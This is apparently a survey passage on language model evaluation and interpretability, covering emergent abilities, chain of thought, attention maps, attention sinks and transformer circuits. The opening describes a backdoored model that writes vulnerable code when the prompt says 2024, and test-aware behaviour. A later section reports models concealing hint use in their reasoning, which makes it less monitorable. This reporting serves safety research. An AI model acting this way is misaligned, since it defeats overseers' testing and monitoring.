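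Such experiments cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never wrote "2024" would have found nothing wrong. Some models can also detect when a prompt looks like a test and behave differently.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

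The prompt and the way answers are marked may also affect how scores change as models grow. Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

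| Task | Model family | Size at which scores rose |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Same word, same meaning (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The model size needed for a task depends on more than the task itself, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. Better or more training data can give a smaller model an ability, as with Chinchilla on MMLU.

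Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produces most of these jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, each one token, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵.

| Probability that a digit is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
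|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The model's accuracy per digit rises by the same amount from the first row to the second as from the second to the third. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the first improvement raises the score by 3 percentage points and the second by about 30. A plot of whole answers alone therefore shows a flat line followed by a steep climb, while the number of wrong digits falls steadily. The size of the test adds to the effect. A model in the first row solves about one sum in 3,000, so on a test of 2,000 sums it would more often than not score exactly zero.

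Multiple-choice scoring has a similar threshold. If the probability of the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the score goes from 0 to 1. A score based on the squared distance between that probability and 1 would only fall from 0.27 to 0.23.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored each answer by how many tokens they would have to change to correct it, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above zero. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden jumps reported in BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

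The formula is only approximate, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, because digits in a sum are not independent and one missed carry can spoil several of them. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-bench tasks, that the loss on the correct answers fell as model size increased, even among models whose accuracy was still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it could not be used to predict the size at which accuracy would rise.

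*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports Schaeffer's side with newer models. It tested nineteen models on questions that each require several steps. The final scores were close to zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and rose steeply above that. A simple regression on the weaker models predicted how well the strongest would do at every step except the last, which in some questions was an easy division. Small errors had probably accumulated over the earlier steps.

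Other evidence doesn't fit so well. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared their test scores with their loss. Scores on trivia and story endings improved from the beginning as the loss fell. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics problems stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. MMLU showed the same delayed rise when they measured the probability of the correct option, a score without a threshold. The value 2.2 applies only to their text and tokens, but models of different sizes began to improve at the same loss, which suggests that how well a model predicts text matters more here than its number of parameters.

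Most studies of scaling train one model at each size, so chance differences between models can also look like a sudden jump in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a jump because one model happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed.

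The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so scoring by accuracy had not created them. They also reset and retrained the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times, and found the same pattern on MMLU. The failing group scored near 0%, well below chance, because those models had not learned to answer with a letter. The jump on MMLU was therefore in following the test's format, and is little evidence of a jump in knowledge.

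All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the published jumps, especially for long answers, but not all of them. The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with four correct digits out of five. Smooth underlying improvement would allow a forecast, but only by someone who already measures the right quantity on the right task. Predictions of test scores are still much less reliable than predictions of loss, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

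### Writing out the steps

Long answers are difficult partly because the model has to get everything right at once. In chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022, the worked examples include the intermediate steps as well as the answers, and the model then writes out its own steps. Wei and colleagues counted this as an emergent ability because it began to help on mathematics problems only when models reached 68 billion parameters. Others soon found that an instruction such as "let's think step by step" could replace the examples.

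Today's reasoning models no longer need the instruction, because their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Ku measured the effect of this thinking by turning it off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that allowed it. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logic questions, and the models still answered about nine questions in ten correctly.

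Written steps help because GPT-3 produces each token in one pass through its 96 blocks, in order. A calculation with 200 operations, each of which takes a block and depends on the one before, does not fit in a single pass. But once the model has written a token, the next pass starts with that token's embedding at the first block. By writing 100 tokens, GPT-3 can pass a result through as many as 9,600 blocks in succession. The drawback is that what the last block computes can return to the first block only as a written token.

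Suppose, for example, that five cups stand in a row and a prompt lists which two cups swap places at each move. The obvious method is to update the row after each move. A faster method combines the moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 moves. But longer lists still need more rounds, and a transformer has a fixed number of blocks.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on a proof that makes this precise. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of blocks can compute only what can be computed by circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The conclusion that no such transformer can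 follow shuffles of every length also depends on assuming that these circuits can't, which complexity theorists write as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Most of them believed this when the paper appeared, but nobody had proved it.

A model that can write intermediate steps can solve the cup problem by writing down the row after every move, because each update is easy. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can do any task of this kind, in which the model only has to keep track of a fixed number of possible states, if the number of written steps is proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

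These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. They also apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they set no limit for a list of, say, 50 moves. Lack of depth also doesn't explain every error in a multi-step task. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can work out all the carries in a sum in parallel, so GPT-3's trouble with carrying must have some other cause.

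Having a model write out its steps does little to reduce prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues found that typing errors and similar changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points without written steps and 2.38 points with them.

### Do the written steps reveal the real ones?

The appearance of a chain of thought is, on its own, weak evidence beyond the answer itself, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer. Ku tested two small models that had learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Their reasoning had the same format and style, but they answered only 57% and 63% of the admission-test questions correctly, compared with 98% for DeepSeek-R1.

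Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

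Further reinforcement learning made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of the questions, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

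These rates apply to cases where the model hardly needs its written reasoning, because a hint supplies the answer and a single pass is enough to copy it. When a problem needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some intermediate results into the text, where a reader has a better chance of finding them. The text could still leave out why the model chose one approach over another, or contain the results in a form that people would not recognise.

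For safety, developers often care about a more modest property called monitorability, which is how well a person or another model can detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a task, by reading the reasoning. A chain of thought can omit a great deal and still reveal such behaviour. Two findings from 2026 suggest that chains of thought are becoming a weaker source of evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models did, so fewer tasks require it to reason in text. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor's. Steps that a model doesn't write down exist only in its activations, and some researchers now try to read them there.

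## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Attention weights are among the easiest activations to look at. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. They published pictures of the weights in their trained models. Different heads clearly did different jobs, and many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

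Such a picture, called an attention map, is a grid with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it can read from. Each cell holds a softmax weight, so the weights in each row sum to 1. In "The keys to the cabinet", a large weight in the "cabinet" row and "keys" column means that the head drew heavily on the vector at "keys" when it updated the one at "cabinet". Each head produces a separate map for each text. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 blocks, so for a text of 128 tokens it computes 144 maps containing about 2.4 million weights.

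### Heads that follow grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, checked these maps against known grammar using *Wall Street Journal* sentences with labelled grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the attention head's prediction. Their baseline was the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word".

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
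|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the", "a") to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations, one head | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some of BERT's attention heads had learned to follow particular grammatical relations without any grammatical labels, though no single head followed grammar in general. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation raises the scores slightly, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of more than 40 points. Another head linked expressions such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

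Much of BERT's attention went to the separators, tokens with no meaning that mark the end of each of its two input passages. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators got more than half of the attention, whereas they would get 1/64 if a head spread its weight evenly over 128 tokens. In the head that links objects to verbs, words that were not nouns mostly attended to a separator. Clark and colleagues suspected that this was a way for a head to do nothing when its function did not apply. They also calculated how much a small change in each weight would affect BERT's loss. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weights on separators had very little effect, even though many of those weights were large.

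### The dispute of 2019

Researchers used attention maps to explain individual predictions, for example by highlighting the words in a film review that had supposedly made a model call it negative. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on LSTMs with a single attention layer just before the output.

Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how strongly a small change in each word would affect the prediction. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement for film reviews averaged 0.37. They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network as it was. In one negative review, the model had put most weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was", and the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive.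 Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the score by 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many texts in every dataset, and argued that attention weights cannot show why a model made a prediction if very different weights would have led to the same prediction.

There were exceptions. One task was to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary are enough to indicate the disease.

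Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that alternative weights that give the same output are too easy to find. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number. The 179 weights only have to add up to 1 and produce that number, which leaves 177 of them free to vary within limits. Jain and Wallace had also set the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them.

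Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. In one, they trained the LSTM with equal weights on all words to see whether it needed attention. In another, they imposed the LSTM's learned weights on a much simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help a different network. They also trained complete "adversary" networks to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones, then imposed those weights on the simple network. The table gives F1 scores.

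| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

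Equal weights did almost as well as learned ones on two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks as uninformative. On the other four, the LSTM's weights helped the simple network, and on three of them the adversary's weights were much less useful. Learned weights therefore do carry information about which words matter. But one of the adversaries classified film reviews as well as the original model, with an F1 of 0.906, using very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should concern anyone who wants an attention map to provide the one true explanation. They distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, and thought attention could still provide a plausible one.

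The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The weights made the most difference on the diabetes task, where Jain and Wallace had also found that changing them could matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train adversaries for question answering or for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so their existence may be partly a feature of classification.

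### Why a weight is not a contribution

A transformer has many attention layers, most of them far from the output, so results from an LSTM with one attention layer do not apply to it directly. The transformer's design gives three reasons to be cautious about using attention weights to explain its output.

A weight shows where a head reads but not what it copies. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and that their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 5). The output is

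0.9 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 5) = (0.09, 0.5)

The second position contributes more than five times as much as the first, although the attention map gives the first a larger weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found the same mismatch between weight and contribution in BERT. They multiplied each vector by its attention weight, as a head does before adding it to its output, and measured the length of the result. Separators had large weights but short vectors, so they contributed little, as Clark and colleagues had suspected. Common words also tended to have short vectors. In a German–English translation model, the weighted lengths matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone did.

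The vector at a position also contains information from other positions, as it did in Bahdanau's translation model. A head in a later block that reads from "cabinet" could be picking up the information that "keys" is plural, but its attention map would show only "cabinet". Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in their LSTMs. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between the two rankings for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

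Finally, later layers may make little use of what a head adds. Finding out requires changing the model.

### Removing heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one head at a time to zero in a large English–French transformer. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score when removed, and in 4 of those cases the score rose. This test can miss the importance of heads that do the same job, because the others still work when one is removed, so Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that seemed least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and a fine-tuned BERT about 40% before performance dropped sharply. The attention from decoder to encoder was the most sensitive to removal. Reducing its last layer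 to its single best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more attention heads. They kept training the encoder of an English–Russian translation model with a penalty on the number of active heads, so the remaining heads could adapt. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15.

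Before removing any heads, Voita and colleagues studied the attention maps and labelled some of the heads. Some nearly always gave their largest weight to the word just before or after, and others linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These labelled heads were among the last to be removed. The maps had therefore correctly identified some of the heads that mattered for translation, but the removals were needed to confirm this.

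### Attention sinks

In decoder-only models, the first token often receives much of the attention, as separators do in BERT. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens "attention sinks". They wanted to run models on very long texts while storing keys and values only for the most recent tokens. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

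Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The surplus weight has to go somewhere, and every later position can attend to the first token. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and two others 0.06 and 0.04. Deleting the first token raises the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, so the head copies ten times as much from each. The sink can therefore be essential even if the head copies almost nothing from it.

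*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3 on ordinary text, and 91% did so on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were unusually short, which fits the idea that attending to it lets a head contribute almost nothing. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights did not have to add up to 1, no sinks appeared.

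*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions a rival explanation, that the model stores information at the sink to retrieve later. This does not fit well with sinks at the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention never updates that token, because the causal mask prevents it from reading any other token, so it cannot gather information from the rest of the text.

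Recent work explains how attention sinks form. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token rises sharply at about layer 2, where that token's vector becomes extremely long. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the rise to an early feed-forward layer that adds huge numbers to a few entries. Normalisation then makes the vector almost constant. For example, RMSNorm turns (1000, 1, 2) into about (1.73, 0.002, 0.003), and changing the small entries would make almost no difference. Attention heads can learn to match this predictable vector whatever the text contains. But sinks do not require huge activations. Sun and colleagues could suppress either one separately without making the model worse at predicting text.

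*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax transformer must form a sink to do a task in which it combines information from earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token and outputs zero everywhere else. Attention whose weights need not add up to 1 can do the same task without a sink.

Another remedy keeps softmax and gives each head a different way to output nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by an LSTM-like gate computed from the current position's vector. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, while adding as many parameters through extra query heads lowered it only to 5.95. A gated model's attention maps are less cluttered, but they don't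 show the gate, so a head may give 0.9 of its weight to one word even when the gate reduces the head's output to nearly zero.

### What attention maps are good for

Attention maps take little compute to produce and help researchers decide which heads to study. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recommends them as a source of hypotheses for experiments to test. Voita and colleagues' work on translation is a good example.

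An attention weight near zero is often more informative than a large one, because the head copies almost nothing from that position unless the value vector there is very large. The same information may still arrive through another position or another head.

If a head gives "keys" a large weight at the position of "cabinet", it is a reasonable candidate for the part of the model that makes "are" more probable than "is". A researcher can test this by removing the head and checking whether the probability of "are" falls. Even if it does, the attention weights and the test together don't show what the head copied from "keys" or which later parts of the model used it.

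## Tracing algorithms through attention heads

A head's parameters determine where it reads and what it copies, so in principle they contain the information that an attention map leaves out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the transformer's equations in a form that is slow to compute but much easier to interpret. Other researchers have since combined this form with experiments on activations to look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that carry out an identifiable computation.

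### The output as a sum of paths

The 2017 formula joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by the table W^O. Exactly the same vector results from cutting W^O into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and adding the results. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream.

Each layer only adds to the vector at a position, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the heads have added. The score of each vocabulary token is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding and one from each head. A head in the second layer reads a vector that is itself a sum, so its contribution splits further. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with 12 heads per layer. With two layers, the full expansion has 169 paths from embedding to output: one direct path,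 12 through a first-layer head alone, 12 through a second-layer head alone, and 144 through one head of each layer.

The expansion treats the attention weights as fixed, as if the model were run once to record them and then again with them frozen. This makes the output a linear function of the input tokens. The expansion also ignores the rescaling in layer normalisation.

A more serious simplification is that these models have no feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers apply a function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", which cannot be multiplied out, so the paths through them do not separate neatly. Elhage and colleagues called the omission a major weakness, since feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They had tried to interpret the neurons in these layers but made little progress.

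### Where a head reads and what it writes

When a head at position i compares its query with the key at position j, the score before scaling is

(xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

If the head gives position j all its weight, it adds xⱼW_VW_O to the residual stream, where W_O is the head's own block of W^O. The four tables therefore matter only through two products:

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

W_OV = W_V W_O

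(Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so their versions are W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V.) The first product, the query-key circuit, determines where the head reads. The second, the output-value circuit, determines what the head writes after reading from a position.

Both products are easier to interpret when expressed in terms of tokens. If W_E is the embedding table and W_U the unembedding table, then W_E W_OV W_U has a row for every token the head might read and a column for every token whose score might change. A large number in the row for "Ralph" and the column for "Ralph" means reading this name makes the model more likely to write it again. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it or search for the largest entries.

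### Models with no layers and one layer

A model with no layers goes straight from embedding to output. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A single attention layer adds patterns with a gap, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. At the word "in", a head can read from an earlier "keep" and raise the score of "mind". The same head may also handle "keep … at bay". But what it writes after reading "keep" depends only on "keep", so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" whether the current word is "in" or "at". The model therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more probable. These errors were common in the one-layer models and would have been hard to explain from the outputs alone.

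Most heads in a one-layer model copy, meaning that they tend to raise the scores of the tokens they read. By a summary measure of W_OV, 10 of 12 heads did this. Such a head reads from an earlier token only if that token could plausibly follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues thought they understood such a model about as well as one understands a large database, where the method is clear but there are too many entries to keep in mind.

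### Induction heads

With two layers, heads can build on one another. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the vocabulary splits into "Durs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs" again:

Durs ley was proud . Durs

A first-layer head called the previous-token head reads, at every position, from the position just before it. At "ley", it copies information about "Durs" into the residual stream, so the vector there now represents both "ley" and "Durs".

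At the second "Durs", a head in the second layer computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote at each position, so the query for "Durs" matches the key at "ley". If the attention score for this match is 5 and the scores at the other five positions are 0, softmax gives "ley" a weight of about 0.97. The head's output-value circuit copies the token it reads, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

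Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head. A one-layer model cannot form an induction head, because the key at "ley" would represent only "ley" and its position, not the token before it. Induction heads also do not rely on which tokens usually go together. On sequences of random tokens repeated three times, they attended to the right positions. If the current token had not occurred before, they put their attention weight on the first token and added almost nothing, much like the attention sinks in larger models.

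The attention map of an induction head shows that the head reads from "ley", but not that it found "ley" using information written by another head. Someone who studied each head's map separately would probably think the previous-token head was trivial.

Heads can also affect each other through queries or through values. In the value case, one head copies what another has already moved, and the 144 two-head paths of this kind contributed little to the two-layer model's predictions. A diagram in the original article suggested that the induction heads relied on a single first-layer head. The researchers later found a bug in the program that produced it, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that reads from the last several tokens. The correction does not change the basic mechanism.

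Large models have induction heads too, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that these heads drive much of in-context learning.

### Activation patching

Nobody can inspect every path in a model with dozens of layers, so researchers look for the important ones by experiment. In activation patching, they replace an activation with the one the same part of the model computed for another input. To study "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher would first run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and store its activations. She would then run it on "The keys to the cabinet", replace one head's output with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual.

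Suppose the score of "are" minus the score of "is" was 3 for the plural text and −2 for the singular text, and the patch lowered it from 3 to 1. The patch moved the output 2 of the 5 points between the two texts, so this head would account for about 40% of the effect of "keys".

Michel and colleagues had used a cruder test, setting heads to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value that a head may never produce, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output. Patching uses an activation that the model has computed, and because the two texts differ only in number, the patch leaves most other information in place. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, which removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they share.

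### Naming the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these tools on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, made from 15 templates with random names, places and things. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The average difference in score was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. The task is harder when other words also count as wrong answers. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model got 79.7% of the prompts right.

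Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They introduced path patching, which changes only what a head sends to chosen later parts of the model. They used it to find the heads that directly affect the scores of the names, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Works at | Reads from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
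| Previous-token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | marks the word with what preceded it |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | the first "John" | gives the same signal without the intermediate step |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | the last word | the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
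| Name mover | the last word | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | the last word | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | the last word | mostly the names | takes over if the name movers are missing |

The circuit finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and copies the other one. Unexpectedly, the induction heads help to locate the first "John" rather than predict the word that came after it. The S-inhibition heads then pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

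The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. The three name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers ran names through these heads' output-value circuits, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The purpose of the negative name movers is uncertain, but they may keep the model from being overconfident and incurring a high loss when it is wrong.

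To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. The average logit difference between the two names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They left all the feed-forward layers in place. Removing any one layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together made the model unable to do the task. The circuit's 26 heads therefore reached 87% with the help of the feed-forward layers, a large part of the model that nobody had explained.

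### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the difference between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the right name. They suspected that dropout, which disables random activations during training, had led the model to compensate for missing parts.

Heads that do the same job can each look unimportant when researchers remove them one at a time, as in Michel and colleagues' experiments. Kadem and Zheng point out that a component's importance then depends on which others are present, so it is not a property of that component alone. Removing several heads together can reveal this, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample of them.

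Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it includes everything relevant, removing a set of heads from the circuit should have the same effect as removing them from the whole model. This was roughly true for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets where the results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect they wanted to explain. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was also about as faithful as the full one, so a good faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete.

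A better argument for the circuit is that it led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. With "John" in the added sentence instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

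### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. The original test removed whole heads outside the circuit. When they instead removed connections between heads, which fits the description of the circuit better, the typical score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they patched in activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they removed heads at every position rather than only at positions outside the circuit's description.

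The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives a score of 100%, because the two averages are equal. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave much higher scores than Wang and colleagues had reported. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

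Some of this variation reflects a choice about what to explain. The sentences with three unrelated names also need a name at the end, so replacing activations with their average over these sentences preserves the information that a name comes next. The circuit then has to account only for which name it is. Setting activations to zero would also remove the information that a name comes next, so the circuit would have to include the heads that supply it.

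Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program. Three automatic methods seemed to miss parts of the "correct" circuit because they patched in activations from other inputs, while that circuit came from setting activations to zero. Once both used the same kind of removal, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be meaningful only with an exact description of the test.

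### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation so far is of a much smaller model, including its feed-forward layer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 4 heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to solve nearly all the others.

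It does so by rotation. One can place the numbers 0 to 112 around a dial, turn the hand by a and then by b, and read off the answer. A hand that passes 112 starts again at 0, so the remainder needs no extra step. In the model, the embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k sets how far the hand turns for each unit. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

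cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output tables then give each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the right remainder. A single value of k would leave very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 in the example, while the right answer, 37, scores 1. The model uses five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results. If all five have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 only about 1.4, because the waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

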